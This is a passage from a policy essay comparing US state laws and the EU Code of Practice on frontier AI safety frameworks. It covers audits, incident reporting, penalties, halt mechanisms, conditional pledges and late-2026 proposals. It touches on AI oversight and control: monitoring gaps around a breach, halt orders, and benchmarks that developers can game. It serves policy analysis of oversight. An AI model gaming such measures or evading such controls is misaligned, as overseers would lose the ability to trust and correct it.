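8. Notice and reasons before the company weakens a rule. Staff, customers and officials could then object while the old rule still applied.
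9. Help where methods are missing. Governments could fund research on tests that nobody can yet run well, such as tests of long-range autonomy.
10. Duties that bind rivals together. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause partly because its competitors were not holding back.

The evidence is strongest for assigned auditors whose work someone else re-checks, because researchers tested that arrangement in a randomised experiment. It is weaker for surprise visits, since factory auditors recorded only slightly more violations when they came unannounced. The evidence for the officer and the notice period is mainly what AI companies have done without them.

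Several of these features do little on their own. An inspector who arrives unannounced can't find a breach if the framework contains no specific commitments, and a large fine is a weak deterrent for a company that decides for itself whether a rule applied.

### What the laws contain

The American laws differ slightly in how much detail they require. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a company to describe how it "approaches" ten topics. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* returns to California's wording. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that New York's first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls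 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's final text requires more detail but still doesn't set a standard for how good a company's approach must be.

The EU's Code of Practice lists measures that its signatories agree to carry out. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes the Code's rules on outside evaluation and incidents.

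| Feature | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific duty | Describe an approach to ten topics | Describe it in detail | As in California | Carry out listed measures through a framework the company writes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Officer who can stop a release | Not required | Not required | Not required, but auditors assess whether responsible senior staff have real power | Defined responsibilities, but no required veto |
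| Fixed-format record | Summaries in any format | Summaries in any format | Machine-readable summaries | A safety report on each model for the AI Office |
| Outsider who rules on thresholds and exemptions | No | No | No | Company decides first; under the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate the model |
| Outside auditor | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028; the company chooses and pays | Outside evaluators of models, with two exemptions |
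| Unannounced checks | None | None | None | None |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As in New York | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Notice before a rule is weakened | No; new text and reasons within 30 days of the change | As in California | As in California | No; the company records its reasons and sends the AI Office the new version |
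| Help with missing methods | A planned public computing cluster, if the state funds it | None | None | None; the Code excuses a company that can't find qualified evaluators |
| Binds rivals | All large developers | All large developers with models in New York | All large developers | Signing is optional, but the AI Act binds non-signers too |

All three American laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, though only California's is in force.

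Auditors under Illinois's law will have to describe any material departure from its requirements, the company's reasons for it, and how the company could comply better. They must also assess whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry out its framework. None of the American laws comes closer than this to requiring an officer who can stop a release. But the company may stop the auditors from taking notes or removing documents, which could make it hard for anyone to re-check their work.

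New York could add some features without passing another law. Its new office can consider further reporting and publication requirements, so it could probably require a fixed-format record for each model, but probably not audits. New York and Illinois both charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. If either legislature extended that charge to cover auditors' fees, the state could assign and pay the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

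An outsider should decide who qualifies for an exemption. Under the EU Code, for example, a company can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find suitable experts. Google gave a reason much like the first when it said existing evaluations covered its updated Deep Think. The second could excuse almost any company, because specialists are scarce. The AI Office could narrow both exemptions by deciding which models are similar and appointing an evaluator when a company says it can't find one.

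### Why the strongest features tend to disappear

CSIS found that the strictest American bills failed and that milder ones, which resembled what companies already did, became law. New York's first bill required outside evaluations, but this requirement was dropped after fierce opposition. California added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, although State Assembly staff had proposed delaying it until 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the business. None of the newer state bills CSIS examined included SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

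Downs and colleagues would predict this, since parties that help write a rule tend to prefer one that changes little. Illinois is a partial exception. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported its bill, including its audit requirement. They may have come to want outside checks, or judged that a compliance audit by a firm they chose would demand little of them.

California's later laws on auditors follow the same pattern. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will set criteria for expert assessors by January 2028, but no company has to hire one. As a modest incentive, a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system can treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the law on registering auditors banned them from taking a job with a company for 12 months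 after auditing it. The final version bans them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

A federal law might replace all three state laws. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, and the White House wants Congress to override such laws. A federal law would be better than three state laws at holding American rivals to the same rules, but if it copied only the requirements the three states share, it would eliminate Illinois's audits.

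### Rewriting one commitment

A company can build most of the ten features into its own framework. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI commits to estimating risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It could replace that commitment with the clauses below. The time limits are only illustrations.

| New clause | Earlier failure it would have exposed |
|---|---|
| Before a model's first test with tools, the company gives it a provisional tier in all four risk categories, no lower than its strongest earlier model's. | OpenAI's silence about the rating of the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach |
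| At least 14 days before a release or large-scale internal use, the company sets a final tier in each category. | The missing tiers for Astra |
| The head of safety signs the tiers. Releasing a model without that signature breaks the framework, whoever ordered it. | Any release that leaders pushed through over their safety staff's objections (outsiders may not know of one) |
| On release day, the company publishes a standard record of the exact model version, the test dates and results, and the safeguards in use. | xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card, and Google's unclear answers about Deep Think |
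| If the company can't measure a risk, the higher tier applies until an outside reviewer accepts a lower one. | OpenAI's decision that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, without a robust test |
| Only the reviewer can grant an exemption, in advance and with published reasons. | xAI's explanation that its limit on lying didn't cover a coding model |
| An auditor assigned by the state visits without warning, chooses which records to read and repeats some of the tests. | Gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of internal runs, which it acknowledged after the breach |
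| The company gives 60 days' notice and its reasons before weakening a clause. The old clause still covers models already in training. | Whether any model near completion would have triggered the pause that Anthropic dropped |

The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, so a duty that began only at release would have come too late. A company can't know a model's tier until it has tested the model, so it needs to assign a cautious provisional tier before testing begins.

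If these clauses had applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would have had to settle the question of autonomy by January 22, 2026, two weeks before the release. It could have shown the reviewer its proxy tests and its experts' opinions. If the reviewer had accepted them, OpenAI could have released the model on time and published the reasons. If not, it would have had to add safeguards against misalignment before using the model widely inside the company. Either way, the Midas Project would have had a ruling to examine.

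The reviewer needs a deadline too, perhaps ten days, or a slow review could become an indefinite ban. The clauses alone wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Staff can use a tier to look up which safeguards a test needs, but California alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections during such tests. A surprise visit might have caught that, if it came at the right time.

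A company can't supply the other features alone. The state has to set the penalties and assign the auditor, and a law or an agreement has to bind its rivals.

### Precise rules age and invite box-ticking

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the current laws by arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. OpenAI's hacking challenges became obsolete, which supports this argument. According to the Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

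The best approach is to set in law the parts of a rule that don't depend on technology, and let an outside body update the rest. The law can specify who signs, when the record is due and who rules on exemptions. A regulator can keep the list of tests and revise it twice a year. This would solve most of the problem of rules going out of date, provided the regulator has staff who understand the tests.

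Defining a law's coverage by a fixed computing threshold is risky. All three American laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed only three notable models above that threshold: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, so the number may well be higher, and outsiders can't easily tell which models the laws cover. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes. The EU's AI Office can itself designate a smaller model as risky enough for the strictest duties.

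The objection about box-ticking is harder to answer. Once a company knows which four tests count, it has less reason to run a fifth, and its staff may learn to pass the four without making the model safer. Auditors could report dangers that the list misses, and the law could require the company to respond publicly to those reports within 30 days. That would help with the dangers an auditor thinks of, but a company could still respond without saying anything substantive.

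### Binding rules can make companies promise less

Fining companies for breaking their promises can raise compliance by leading them to promise less. For example, a company might make ten promises and keep six if nobody could enforce them, but make only the five it was sure of keeping if it could be fined. Its compliance would rise from 60 percent to 100 percent, but it would keep one fewer promise. Whether the public is better off depends on which promise was lost. OpenAI and Anthropic may already have responded this way, since each wrote a separate, less demanding document to comply with the law.

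A legislature can limit the damage from weak frameworks by imposing some duties on companies regardless of what their frameworks contain, as the EU does. In the US, these minimum requirements could start with provisions that several companies already have. Judging by SaferAI's scores, copying the best existing provisions would strengthen the weaker frameworks a great deal. However, companies might hesitate to be the first to adopt a new safeguard if they expect the state to make it compulsory.

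Above the legal minimum, the state could leave companies free to make ambitious promises and punish them only for lying about whether they keep those promises. SB 53 already bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The ban covers more than the framework the law requires, so it could also apply to claims about a voluntary policy. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which protects a company that tries to keep a promise and fails, but it doesn't stop a company from dropping the promise.

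Nobody yet knows enough to set a good legal minimum for safeguards against loss of control, where most of OpenAI's own tiers are still exploratory. A weak minimum could make weak practice look official, and a strict one might require safeguards that don't work. The state could require a company to treat an unmeasured danger as serious and record how it is managing that danger, but this doesn't resolve the trade-off between making rules binding and making them ambitious.

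### Penalties can discourage candour

SB 53's penalties may give a company a reason to hide an incident. Suppose a company breaks its framework and causes an incident that it has to report. If it reports the incident, it could be fined $1 million for the breach. Hiding it could add another $1 million fine for not reporting, but the company would owe either fine only if someone found out. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, the expected fine for hiding the incident is 20 percent of $2 million, or $400,000, which is less than the $1 million it could owe after reporting.

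To encourage companies to report their own breaches, a legislature has to set lower fines for reported breaches than for concealed ones. Raising both fines equally wouldn't help. Suppose the fine were $100,000 for a breach that a company reported promptly and $50 million for one that it concealed. If concealed breaches had a 20% chance of being discovered, the expected cost of concealment would be $10 million, far more than the fine for reporting. The EPA's Audit Policy similarly reduces penalties for factories that report their own violations.

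Leniency for companies that report their own incidents reduces only the penalties that the legislature controls. A company that reports a serious incident may still face lawsuits from victims, a case in another state, lost customers and bad press. The state can keep reports confidential, as SB 53 does, but then outsiders can't check what officials do with them. When an incident has killed people, most voters would not accept leniency in exchange for disclosure, and perhaps they shouldn't. There is no good way to encourage self-reporting in those cases, so the state has to rely on inspectors and employees to detect incidents.

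### Pledges that wait for rivals to sign

A company that fears falling behind can offer a conditional pledge, which takes effect only when named rivals make the same promise. To see why this helps, suppose two companies can each release a model now or spend another month testing it. The figures are invented, and each is relative to the outcome in which both companies release now.

| | Rival tests for a month | Rival releases now |
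|---|---|---|
| Company tests for a month | Gains $10 million | Loses $100 million |
| Company releases now | Gains $50 million | No change |

Two rival companies each gain a little if both test before release, because testing lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. But each does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. An unconditional pledge to test could cost a company $100 million, so neither makes one. A conditional pledge, which binds a company only if its rival also signs, costs nothing if the rival refuses and brings the company $10 million if both sign and keep their word.

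The pledge gives both companies a reason to sign, but once it takes effect, a company that secretly skips the tests gains $50 million instead of $10 million. To deter this, the expected penalty has to exceed the $40 million difference. That requires a penalty above $50 million if the chance of detection is 80 percent, and above $200 million if it is 20 percent.

A conditional pledge is believable only if every signer accepts the inspectors and can't easily escape the penalty for cheating. Each company could deposit money with a third party and lose it if it cheats. The pledge also needs a public trigger, such as a list of signatures. Some companies' frameworks already make a pause or a safeguard depend on what rivals do. If the company judges whether a rival has met the condition, outsiders can't easily tell whether its stated reason is genuine or an excuse.

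Choosing which developers must sign before a pledge takes effect is harder. If every developer in the world must sign, any one of them can block the pledge, but if only three must, a fourth may take their customers. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. This rule let it start without the United States, but it then needed Russia, which gained bargaining power. An AI pledge could set a similar threshold based on shares of computing power, though companies would have to disclose their shares.

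Rivals that agree to delay their products might also break competition law. A government could grant an exemption or impose the delay by statute. A statute is the safer choice where one government has authority over all the main rivals, because no company has to trust another to keep its promise. Where the rivals fall under different governments, a conditional pledge or a treaty may be the only option.

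### The November 2026 proposals

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law with several of the ten features. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period is specific, time-bound and fairly easy to observe, and it would apply to rivals too. The government's power to block training would give an outsider the final decision, which companies now make themselves.

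Much of the plan's effect would depend on how a "much stronger" model is defined and who chooses the evaluators. Without a definition, companies will argue about the phrase, as Google and its critics argued about a "material" increase in performance. The evaluators will be more independent if the company doesn't choose them. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The concern is reasonable, because large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. A revenue threshold like SB 53's would reduce that advantage, and the plan would also restrict Anthropic itself.

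*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's new internal rules. OpenAI now writes safety cases and reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. This covers the internal stage, where the Hugging Face breach happened and where the laws are weakest. The rules include a system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is unusually easy to check, since an inspector could arrive unannounced, order a halt and time it. A safety case is much harder to judge, and OpenAI can still revise its own rules.

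On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal would bind rivals and could work as a conditional pledge. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

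A shared number would be much more specific than most existing thresholds, but it may measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies would also have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its score. An outside examiner could make gaming harder by testing models on unpublished text, but that wouldn't answer the other two objections. But Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, so the companies may find a better measure. They would still need an outsider to decide which safeguards are adequate.

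The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has the fewest of the ten features. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Shared alerts could be useful, since companies can learn from one another's near misses. A deadline and a common definition of a serious incident would let outsiders tell whether the signers were sending the alerts.
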